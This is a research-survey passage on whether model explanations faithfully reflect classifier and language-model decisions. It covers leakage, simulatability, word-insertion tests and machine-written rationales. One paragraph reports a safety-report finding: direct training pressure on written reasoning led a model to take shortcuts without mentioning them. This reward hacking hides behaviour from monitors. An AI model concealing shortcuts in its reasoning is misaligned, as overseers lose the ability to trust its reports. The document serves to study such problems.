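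Camburu and colleagues then read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs and scored those for pairs the network had labeled correctly. Of these explanations, 34.68% were correct when the network chose the label first and 64.27% when it wrote the explanation first. They concluded that the explain-then-predict system gives better grounds for trusting that a correct label was chosen for the right reasons.

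These percentages measure plausibility. The order of the steps accounts for only part of the difference. The researchers tuned the first network for label accuracy and the explanation-writing network for its explanations. The network that wrote better explanations also had an attention mechanism. Without attention, 49.8% of its explanations were correct.

Similarity to human wording was an even poorer guide. The predict-then-explain network's explanations scored 22.40 against two human explanations on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, and a third human explanation scored 22.51. The network's explanations therefore resembled human ones about as much as human ones resembled each other, even though most of the network's explanations that the researchers checked were wrong.

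### Explanations that give away the label

Camburu and colleagues also trained a network to predict the label from a human explanation without seeing either sentence, and it was right 96.83% of the time. They had asked annotators for explanations that made sense on their own, and many annotators used wording typical of one label. For example, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat" clearly belongs to a pair labeled neutral.

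Revealing the label in this way is called leakage. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue in *NILE* that leakage undermines the explain-then-predict design. The first model must already have worked out the correct label to write an explanation for it, and the second model then only has to recognize the style of the explanation.

For example, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions in this dataset. The first model could predict contradiction because of that word, then use both sentences to generate the explanation "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". The second model would predict contradiction from the explanation, and deleting the explanation would change its prediction. Yet the explanation would not show that the system's decision came from the word "sleeping". Similarly, the few words that a selector passes to a predictor may not show why the selector chose them.

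Camburu and colleagues found some evidence that shortcuts help less with explaining than with labeling. Networks that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. Writing a good explanation evidently requires the first sentence. But a model could still choose its label from a shortcut and use the first sentence only to justify it.

### NILE: choosing between explanations

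Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, uses separate models to generate explanations and choose the label. It trains three copies of the language model GPT-2, each on human explanations for one label. For every sentence pair, one copy generates an explanation of why the second sentence follows from the first, another of why it contradicts the first, and the third of why it does neither. A RoBERTa classifier then predicts a label from the sentences and explanations, and the system outputs the explanation generated for that label.

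In the simplest version, RoBERTa scores each explanation separately, together with the two sentences. If it ignored the explanations, all three scores would be the same, and it couldn't choose a label. A second version also counts evidence against one label as evidence for another. If the best explanation for "follows" is "A dog is a cat", the pair is probably a contradiction. A third version joins all three explanations into one text.

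RoBERTa could still identify from the wording that an explanation argues for contradiction, then use the sentences alone to predict whether they contradict each other. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the classifier had to choose the right explanation over explanations of the same type taken from other pairs. The table shows accuracy on validation data with and without this extra training.

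| Version of NILE | Normal input | Explanations removed | Explanations swapped with those of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, no extra training | 91.6% | 33.8% | 88.1% |
| Evidence for and against, no extra training | 91.6% | 33.8% | 89.6% |
| Joined explanations, no extra training | 91.7% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Separate scores, extra training | 91.3% | 33.8% | 35.3% |
| Evidence for and against, extra training | 91.2% | 33.8% | 31.6% |

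The version with joined explanations hardly used them, since removing them lowered accuracy by only half a point. The first two versions relied on which label an explanation supported but hardly used its content. Removing the explanations reduced their accuracy to chance, but when Kumar and Talukdar swapped in explanations that were about different sentences and argued for the same labels, accuracy fell by only 2 to 3.5 points. A deletion test alone would therefore overstate how much these versions depended on their explanations.

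With the extra training, swapping explanations also reduced accuracy to about chance, so their content now affected the predictions. This is an improvement, although the training examples closely resembled the test. Swapped explanations are also usually off topic, so RoBERTa might pass just by checking that an explanation mentions the right people or objects, then choosing the label from the sentences as before. A harder test would swap in explanations that are on topic but give a bad reason. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain and regard the chance to test for them as NILE's main advantage.

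In a predict-then-explain system built for comparison, RoBERTa chose the label from the sentences alone, and the system then displayed the explanation GPT-2 had written for that label, so the explanation couldn't have affected the prediction. Even so, five annotators judged an average of 81.4 of its first 100 explanations correct, compared with 82.4 and 81.4 for the two versions of NILE with extra training. Human judges therefore couldn't have detected that NILE used its explanations to choose labels and the other system didn't.

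Linking NILE's predictions to its explanations lowered accuracy only slightly on e-SNLI, where NILE scored about 91% on the test set and the predict-then-explain system scored 91.5%. The drop was larger on MNLI, whose sentence pairs come from other sources. NILE scored 73% there, compared with 79% for the predict-then-explain system.

### Does the explanation help an observer predict the label?

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that does not simply reward human-sounding text. A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs, and a good explanation should make this easier. An explanation that leaks the label makes prediction too easy, so the score handles leaking and non-leaking explanations separately.

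The observer is itself a model, T5-Base, a network that takes text as input and produces text as output. It predicts the classifier's label three times: from the text, from the explanation, and from both. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Within each group, the researchers calculate

gain = accuracy with text and explanation − accuracy with text alone

The leakage-adjusted score, or LAS, is the average of the two gains. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. For these, seeing the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%, a gain of 20 points. For the other 100, it lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises by 17 points, but LAS is only 5, because the small non-leaking group counts as much as the large leaking one.

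Hase and colleagues compared four systems built from T5-Base. Two used a single model to produce both labels and explanations. In the other two, one model wrote the explanations first, and a second model received them along with the text.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI: observer accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: observer accuracy | CoS-E: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
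| One model, explains without seeing the label | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| One model, explains its predicted label | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Explain, then predict | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Explain every label, then choose | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

When one model explained its predicted label on e-SNLI, the observer could predict that label almost perfectly, mostly because the explanations leaked it. On the commonsense questions in CoS-E, explanations produced the same way gave no clear benefit once the researchers adjusted for leakage. When the model wrote explanations without seeing its label, those that didn't leak the label tended to mislead the observer.

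Human explanations also leak the label, about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% on CoS-E, so leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. But it leaves few non-leaking examples on e-SNLI, which makes the scores uncertain. The "explain every label, then choose" method scores 6.7 ± 4.5 (95% confidence interval), so its lead over human explanations may be due to chance.

The researchers also collected 902 quality ratings from Mechanical Turk workers. LAS didn't correlate well with them. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the observer could guess the label from the explanation alone. Raters seem to have favored explanations that pointed clearly to an answer, and an explainer can write such explanations without any information about how the classifier found that answer.

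Hase and colleagues then tried to train leakage out of the explanations by adding this loss:

−[α log p(label | text, explanation) − (1 − α) log p(label | explanation)]

The gradient-based training rewards explanations that help an observer that also has the text, and penalizes those that reveal the label on their own. For one model on CoS-E, leakage fell from 86% to 75%. Only one of four changes in leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was statistically significant.

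LAS has a more basic limitation as a test of faithfulness, because it uses only the text, the predicted label and the explanation. Classifiers A and B give the same labels to every review in which "sequel" and the sentiment agree. On a test set of such reviews, a separate explainer would get the same LAS for both, even though its explanations are true of only one. To distinguish the classifiers, a researcher must look inside them or change the reviews.

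### One model for both outputs

When one model produces both the label and the explanation, the two may depend on the same computation. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested whether they do in T5-Base, trained on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E to write a label followed by an explanation.

Explain-then-predict is poorly suited to tasks like CoS-E because the model choosing the answer sees the explanation and the answer choices but not the question. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time," which doesn't tell the model what was asked. On the first version of CoS-E, a model given only human explanations and answer choices was 84.8% accurate, and adding the questions raised this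 to 90.4%. Accuracy was only 53.5% with explanations from a model that had never trained on the answers, compared with 62.0% with explanations from the joint model.

To test the joint model, the researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. If the noise made the labels unreliable but left the explanations good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected. On the first version of CoS-E, labels and explanations both stayed good at noise levels up to 15 and became unreliable at about 20. For the hamburger question, T5 still answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation at 15. At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

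In a second test, the researchers calculated gradients separately for the label and the explanation. They hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of input words with the largest gradients for one output, retrained the model, and measured the effect on the other output. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the label also harmed the explanations more than hiding random words did.

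Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these tests as a necessary check, not proof of faithfulness. The tests may also be easy to pass. Enough noise will disrupt almost any network, and the word "hamburger" is useful for both answering the question and explaining the answer, even if two unrelated models are used. Running the same tests on a classifier with a separate explainer would show how much of the agreement comes from using one model for both.

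### What happens when one word changes?

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, changed the texts. Their test has three steps:

1. Insert a word or short phrase into the text.
2. Check whether the predicted label changes.
3. If it does, check whether the new explanation mentions any of the inserted words.

If inserting words into an input changes the model's prediction and the explanation mentions none of those words, it omits the cause of the change. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second describes "a tall person in a suit". The model predicted neutral. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the prediction to contradiction, but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue".

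The test could also show when a separately trained explainer doesn't match the classifier. Inserting "sequel" into a glowing review would make classifier B label it negative. The explainer would then probably cite something a person might dislike, without mentioning "sequel".

Atanasova and colleagues tested the same four arrangements as Hase and colleagues, also with T5-Base. They inserted words into the test examples, using both random adjectives and adverbs and words chosen by a second T5 model trained for this purpose. The table shows the share of all test examples where they found an insertion that changed the label but did not appear in the explanation. ComVE asks which of two sentences contradicts common sense.

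| Arrangement | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, explains without seeing the label | 34.6% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| One model, explains its predicted label | 31.1% | 48.6% | 42.9% |
| Explain, then predict | 35.6% | 59.0% | 48.7% |
| Explain every label, then choose | 37.0% | 52.0% | 51.9% |

The researchers tried many insertions per example and counted the example if any succeeded, so these figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. A longer search would find more failures, and explanations that pass may be unfaithful in other ways. Among the examples whose label an insertion changed, the explanation omitted the inserted words about half the time on e-SNLI and more than 80% of the time on CoS-E.

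"Explain every label, then choose" did best of the four models on LAS but has the highest failure rate here on two of the three datasets. Each study trained its own models, so the comparison is loose. The two results are compatible, because an explanation can help an observer predict a label without naming what would change it.

A second test builds a new input from the explanation. If a model relied on the stated reasons, those reasons should lead it to the same label. When T5 explained a neutral prediction with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat", the researchers gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair. T5 then predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. On ComVE, this test found unfaithful explanations for 23% to 40% of examples. The single model that explains its predicted label had the highest rate, though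 it had done best on the word-insertion test. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the four arrangements across tests.

The insertion test also has weaknesses. An inserted word might change the label by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text, in which case it would be less serious for the explanation to omit the word. The researchers expect this to be rare but did not check. Their automatic check looks only for the exact words, so it would miss paraphrases, although they found none when they read 800 explanations. An explanation that copied the entire text would always pass without identifying what mattered.

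Researchers still use the method. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applies it with 20 different insertions per example, written by a GPT model so that the altered sentences make sense.

### An explainer that reads attention

An explainer can receive more than a label from the classifier. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, January 2026) introduced ExpNet, a network that predicts human highlights from the attention weights of a BERT classifier. ExpNet has only 417 trainable parameters and leaves the classifier unchanged. For each word piece, it reads 24 numbers from BERT's last layer, which measure how much the marker at the start of the text attends to the piece, and how much the piece attends to the marker, in each of the 12 sets of attention weights. It turns these numbers into one score using a hidden layer of 16 units.

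Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The tasks were detecting hate speech in HateXplain, classifying sentiment in SST, and spotting ungrammatical sentences in the CoLA dataset. HateXplain has human highlights. For the other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training highlights and people annotated the test texts.

| Token F1 with human highlights | SST | CoLA | HateXplain |
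|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 other attribution methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet matched the highlights best on all three tasks, including on kinds of text it had not been trained on. Some of its advantage may come from the fact that it could mark any number of words, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number per text. When Mihaila compared rankings of words, which need no cutoff, ExpNet came first only on SST. On CoLA, randomly chosen words outscored all 12 other methods, so outscoring those methods there is only weak evidence in ExpNet's favor.

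Unlike an explainer that sees only the label, ExpNet could in principle distinguish classifiers A and B, because their attention might differ. But its training doesn't reward it for doing so, because the target is always the human highlight. If B attends strongly to "sequel" and the human highlight is "tedious", ExpNet learns to ignore the resulting attention pattern and use one that picks out "tedious".

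One of Mihaila's comparisons suggests that ExpNet can learn from signals that played no part in the classifier's decision. BERT computes the label from the marker's final vector. In the last layer, the 12 weights for a word's attention to the marker affect only that word's final vector, which the classifier discards, so they can't have influenced the label. Yet on HateXplain, an explainer that used only these weights to locate the words people would highlight scored 0.503. One that used only the marker's attention to the words scored 0.484, and the full ExpNet scored 0.473.

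Mihaila trained ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, so that it would learn patterns associated with successful reasoning. But a classifier can reach the correct label for reasons other than the annotators', as classifier B does whenever "sequel" appears in a negative review.

ExpNet's evaluation measures agreement with human highlights, not faithfulness to the classifier. Mihaila considers this more principled than deletion tests, partly because a network may compensate for a deleted word by using others. That criticism of deletion tests is fair, but agreement with people can't replace a faithfulness test. Mihaila recommends treating ExpNet's output as aligned with annotators' reasoning, not as ground truth. A more direct test would be to plant a spurious cue in the classifier's training data and check whether ExpNet highlights it.

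### Training on measured behavior

Developers can train an explainer on records of the classifier's behavior rather than on a person's reasons for calling a review negative. They remove "sequel" from the review, run the classifier again and record whether the label changes. Removing the word changes classifier B's label but not A's, so an explainer trained on such records has to distinguish the two classifiers to reduce its loss.

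*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) applies this idea to large language models, training them to describe measured facts about a target model, including the effects of removing parts of its input and of replacing some of its internal activity. The target explained itself better than other models explained it, even more capable ones. The more another model resembled the target, the better it explained the target.

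These results support the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer can't reliably recover from its behavior, but the overall evidence is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge yes-or-no claims about how a model would behave if something about its situation changed. Both became much better at judging new claims about themselves, including claims based on a different source of prompts. But after training on the same kind of data about the other model, each judged claims about the other just as well as the other judged claims about itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result: models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that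 of other models.

A separate explainer can learn accurate information about another model if it is trained to predict what that model does. In the earlier systems, explanations failed to match the classifier mainly because the explainers were trained on human reasons, and putting the explainer inside the classifier wouldn't fix that by itself. However, the new experiments used general language models, not classifiers like BERT. An explainer trained this way may also be accurate only about the kinds of change to the text that its developers measured. For example, it could correctly predict that removing "sequel" wouldn't change the label without identifying what the label does depend on.

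Training can also make a model's own account of its work less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The estimate comes from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop. Unlike in training on human explanations, the model had no human reasons to imitate.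 The pressure discouraged it from writing certain things in its reasoning, where it had previously disclosed most of its shortcuts, whereas an explainer trained on human reasons may never have had any information about the classifier's decision.

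## Can language models supply the explanations instead?

Large language models can highlight words or write reasons for almost any text, and several recent projects have used them in place of human annotators. Yessenalina and colleagues found in 2010, before these models existed, that automatic highlights were as useful as human ones for classifying sentiment. Adapting the newer methods to another task takes only written instructions and a few human examples.

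### From 30 examples to 6,000

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a three-step procedure to create highlights for two datasets that had none: CoLA and SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels.

1. They calibrated on HateXplain. Four language models labeled posts and marked the words that supported each label, and the researchers compared these marks with the human highlights.
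2. For each new dataset, they collected 30 examples with human highlights, tried seven versions of the instructions, and kept the version that performed best.
3. The chosen model labeled and highlighted training texts in bulk. The researchers kept a text only if the model's label matched the dataset's, then spot-checked the rest for incoherent highlights.

This produced highlights for 5,971 training texts from SST-2 and 2,426 from CoLA. Highlighting the SST-2 texts alone would have taken about 180 hours at the speed of Joshi and colleagues' crowd workers.

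On SST-2, people had not marked about four in ten of the words the model marked (precision 0.58), and the model missed almost a quarter of the words people had marked (recall 0.77). The missed words are the greater concern, because Carton and colleagues found that missing words do more harm than extra ones. The model's highlights matched people's better on CoLA (precision 0.85, recall 0.92), perhaps because a grammatical error is usually in one place.

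These scores may be somewhat high, since the researchers also used them to choose the instructions. Which model wrote the highlights is also unclear, because the appendix lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the main text lists Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mihaila and colleagues used a small sample of the highlights to refine the instructions for a new attribution method. They didn't train a classifier on the highlights, so their work shows how to produce machine highlights but not whether training on them improves a classifier.

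### What the label filter checks

A model that mistakes a positive review for a negative one will mark words that seem to justify "negative". The filter in step 3 removes such cases, but it compares only the labels, so it keeps a bad explanation when the label is correct.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, give an example from their filtered data. A customer liked one program so much that they "found no use for the bundled nomad explorer software". The dataset labels this negative, and GPT-3.5 reached the same label by arguing that not needing the software indicates a negative experience. A stronger model, GPT-4o, reviewed 360 of GPT-3.5's explanations and rejected only this one, because the customer might not have needed a second program. A person then overruled GPT-4o. The filter can't help here because it checks the label, which was correct whether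 or not the explanation was.

Repeated attempts weaken the filter further. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 up to ten times on each text and kept explanations that led to the correct answer. On a task with two categories, random guessing would reach the correct answer at least once for 99.9% of texts.

The filter also leaves ambiguous or ironic texts without explanations most often, because a language model is most likely to mislabel them. Joshi and colleagues got their best results by highlighting snippets in which no word stood out to the classifier, so the filter may remove some of the texts where a highlight would help most.

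In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave the model the correct label and asked it only for the reasoning. Two annotators rated these explanations higher than ones written without the label. However, a model given the label can justify it without working it out, so its agreement with the label is no longer evidence that it understood the text.

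### A thousand explanations or ten thousand

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, tested whether machine-written explanations could replace human ones in training Qwen3-8B, a language model far larger than BERT. The task was to decide whether two numbers in a company's documents refer to the same fact. Eight professional annotators wrote explanations for 10,000 pairs, and two financial experts checked them.

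The model first learned to write an explanation followed by an answer. It then went through reinforcement learning on 100,000 pairs that had labels but no explanations. It wrote its own reasoning for each pair and received a reward if the final answer was correct. The table gives results on annual reports.

| Explanations used in the first stage | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human | 92.3% | 83.2% |
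| 1,000 human | 91.8% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 human, a quarter of them made wrong | 91.7% | 82.6% |
| 1,000 machine-written, following a set procedure | 92.2% | 83.6% |
| 1,000 copied from a reasoning model's own working | 90.4% | 79.4% |
| None | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Classifiers trained on the machine-written explanations performed about as well as those trained on ten times as many human ones. On a second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, accuracy was 88.2% with 1,000 machine-written explanations and 87.9% with 1,000 human ones.

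People still had to supply the procedure. For the matching task, the instructions were to find each number in its context, work out what it measures, match up names and dates, and then decide. The instructions also included two human explanations as examples. Pang and colleagues withheld the correct answer so that the model couldn't take a shortcut to it. When they instead copied the same large model's working without this guidance, the results were worse on both tasks.

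They conclude that the trained model mainly learns the procedure, and that the number and correctness of the explanations matter much less. The first-stage results fit that conclusion less well, because F1 was 59.4% after training on 10,000 human explanations and 49.1% after training on 1,000. Reinforcement learning then almost eliminated this difference, so the method works with few explanations partly because it has many labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the model in the last row trained on all 100,000 labels or only 10,000, so the total benefit of explanations is uncertain.

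The third row shows that accuracy can be a poor way to judge explanations. GPT-4.1 had rewritten 250 of the explanations, a quarter of the training set, to be wrong, and accuracy hardly changed.

### When explanations lower accuracy

Both of Pang and colleagues' tasks follow a fixed procedure that can be written down. On a wider range of tasks, training on explanations often makes a model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with up to 20,000 explained examples for each, and compared it with the same model trained on labels alone. Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four math datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, it fell by 9.2 points.

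Explanations tended to help most where the label-only model did worst. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to this trend, which implies that explanations stop helping once the label-only model is about 84% accurate. (This figure treats the plus sign in their printed formula as a minus, to match their graph.) Many text classifiers exceed that accuracy.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced each explanation with a meaningless sequence of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level on all three datasets tested, so the harm came from the content of the explanations, not from their length. The researchers also read 100 cases that only the label-trained model got right. The reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and restated the question in 23. For example, a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference belonged under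 science and technology, but the model chose business because it reasoned that the item concerned a company's decisions.

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in language understanding tasks. They used Qwen1.5 models of several sizes and 34 Chinese datasets, for which a large commercial model wrote about 250,000 explanations. The table shows average scores on five tasks.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
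|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Explanation, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then explanation | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate examples, one shared loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate examples, separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last method beat labels alone at every size. Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the loss treats long explanations. Language models usually average the loss over all the words or word pieces they have to predict. If the label is one piece and the explanation 99, the label contributes only 1% of the terms in

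shared loss = (label losses + explanation losses) / (label pieces + explanation pieces)

The successful method averages each part separately and adds the results:

separate losses = average label loss + average explanation loss

Zhu and colleagues' meaningless sequences were just as long as real explanations but did no harm. That fits this account, because a model quickly learns to predict a fixed sequence, which then adds almost nothing to the loss. Real explanations remain hard to predict, so their loss keeps competing with the label's.

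Training with separate losses also worked better than training on labels alone for tasks left out of training. On detecting a writer's stance, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.4 with explanations and 87.0 without. This gain resembles the out-of-domain gains from human highlights.

With this method, the model gives its label first and writes a reason only if a user asks for one, so the reason can't have influenced the label. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know why the model chose that label. Shi and colleagues had people rate such explanations, and they scored about as well as the commercial model's. One of the criteria is called faithfulness, but Shi and colleagues define it as fitting the text and the label, which is closer to what this report calls plausibility.

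### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

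Training on explanations reduced this gap on 12 of the 18 datasets, compared with training on labels alone. On the five datasets where it helped most, four of which were math datasets, the average gap fell from 0.506 to 0.059. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on labels keeps lowering its loss by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, and that also having to predict a long explanation limits this.

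However, changes in calibration and accuracy were correlated. According to the fitted line, explanations improve calibration unless they lower accuracy by more than about 6 points. On QQP, accuracy fell by more than that, and the calibration gap grew by 0.032. On customer reviews, neither accuracy nor calibration changed by more than half a point. The large improvements in calibration are therefore weak evidence about ordinary text classification.

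### Moderation classifiers

Moderation classifiers, also called guardrails, screen the requests people send to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. GuardReasoner, a 2025 system, writes out its reasoning before each verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether the reasoning helps by training the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways on GuardReasoner's 127,465 training examples. One version was trained to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to give only the verdict.

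| Model | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-Base | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | – | 82.90 |

The scores are average F1 over three moderation tasks. The original GuardReasoner of the same size, which had additional training, scored 82.05. ModernBERT, an encoder with about a third as many parameters, scored slightly higher without any reasoning and with about a hundredth of the computation.

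ModernBERT also did better when false alarms had to be rare. When each system's threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless texts, ModernBERT caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. Na explains that the reasoning model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, which made it hard to rank doubtful cases. The two systems differ in design as well as in reasoning, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table.

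Na argues that the written reasoning often justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When the model wrote new reasoning for the same text, the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state also assigned "harmful" a probability of about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict.

The second result is the better evidence, because a model that does use its reasoning should also give stable verdicts if it finds the same good reason each time. A researcher could test whether the model uses its reasoning by replacing that reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and checking whether the model's verdict changes to match.

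Other recent guardrails learn from written reasoning but don't normally show it. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses written explanations as targets early in training, then trains the model to compress the reasoning into internal steps. The model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives a verdict along with the words that make a request unsafe, and can reconstruct its reasoning on demand. The reconstructions closely resemble the reasoning of the model it learned from, with similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.89. This similarity is a kind of plausibility, measured against another model's reasoning instead of a person's.

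### A reward model trained on human reasons

A reward model judges which of two chatbot replies is better, and developers use its judgments to train the chatbot. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on human experts' written explanations, which GPT-5 split into short, separate points. The reward model listed its own reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict, and another language model matched that list against the expert's points.

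Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. At the first match, all of the model's reasons so far are matches, and at the third, two out of three are. The score for reasons is

(1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

The final reward is this score if the verdict is correct and zero otherwise. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

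| Qwen3 reward model | Benchmark average, verdicts only | Benchmark average, verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 80.3% | 84.6% |

Human reasons clearly improved these models' verdicts and also changed the reasons the models gave. Before training, a model recovered 25% of the experts' points. That share fell to 21% when training rewarded only verdicts, and rose to 37% when it rewarded both verdicts and reasons. The improvement mostly failed to carry over to creative writing annotated by other people, where the share went from 24% to 25% after training.

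Wang and colleagues describe a correct verdict with the wrong reasons as a form of deception and present their method as the solution. But their measure compares the model's stated reasons with human reasons, which can't show that the model reached its verdict because of the reasons it listed. The failed experiment that rewarded only the reasons shows that a model's verdict can be disconnected from them.

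The researchers also doubt that language models can replace the experts. The best of the 19 models they tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Newer models may do better, and a second expert would also miss some points, given how much the annotators of the 2007 film reviews differed.

### Whose reasons are they?

Having Claude highlight the words instead of a person lowers the cost, but it adds a second model whose basis for choosing labels is unknown. A person who highlights "tedious" in a negative review is giving their own account of why they chose the label. Claude's highlight of the same word is not a person's account, and it may not show why Claude chose the label either. A classifier trained on highlights from either source may still rely on other words.

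Training can make a model's reasons and answers agree without showing that the reasons led to the answers. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that models for images and text became about 9 percentage points more consistent after training on explanations written to fit the correct label. Such training directly rewards this consistency, and a model could achieve it by choosing an answer first and then writing a reason to match.

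Pang and colleagues ran a more informative test. They changed single words in their model's written reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. Influential words included "different" and "not", which nearly state the answer, but also "annual" and "operating income", which describe what a number measures. The second group is some evidence that the answer depended on the content of the reasoning. The researchers measured which words were influential, but not how often the stated reasons as a whole determined the answer.

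Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, had Claude models judge whether one concept is essential to another, such as verbal communication to mentoring. They put explanations in the instructions as examples and did no training. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, machine-written explanations raised F1 by up to 0.17 over human ones. However, software had generated six candidates for each machine explanation and picked those that worked best, while the human explanations were notes from meetings held to settle disagreements.

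The best version of the system disagreed with the annotators' agreed labels in 16 test cases. The annotators read its reasoning and sided with it every time, taking about one minute per case, compared with the four they had needed to agree on a label by discussion. The system may well have been right in all 16, but the annotators had read a fluent argument for only one side, the situation that worries Jacovi and Goldberg. Showing them an equally fluent argument for the other label would have tested whether the evidence or the writing had persuaded them.

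Machine highlights can also affect the standard for judging explanations. The main text of *LIME-LLM* describes two people independently annotating the test texts for SST-2 and CoLA, while the appendix describes them verifying highlights a language model had already made. If the appendix is correct, part of their high agreement on SST-2 (0.84, where 1 is perfect) could come from starting with the same highlights, and an explanation method could score well by matching the language model's choices. To keep a human standard, annotators need to highlight the test texts before they see the machine's version.
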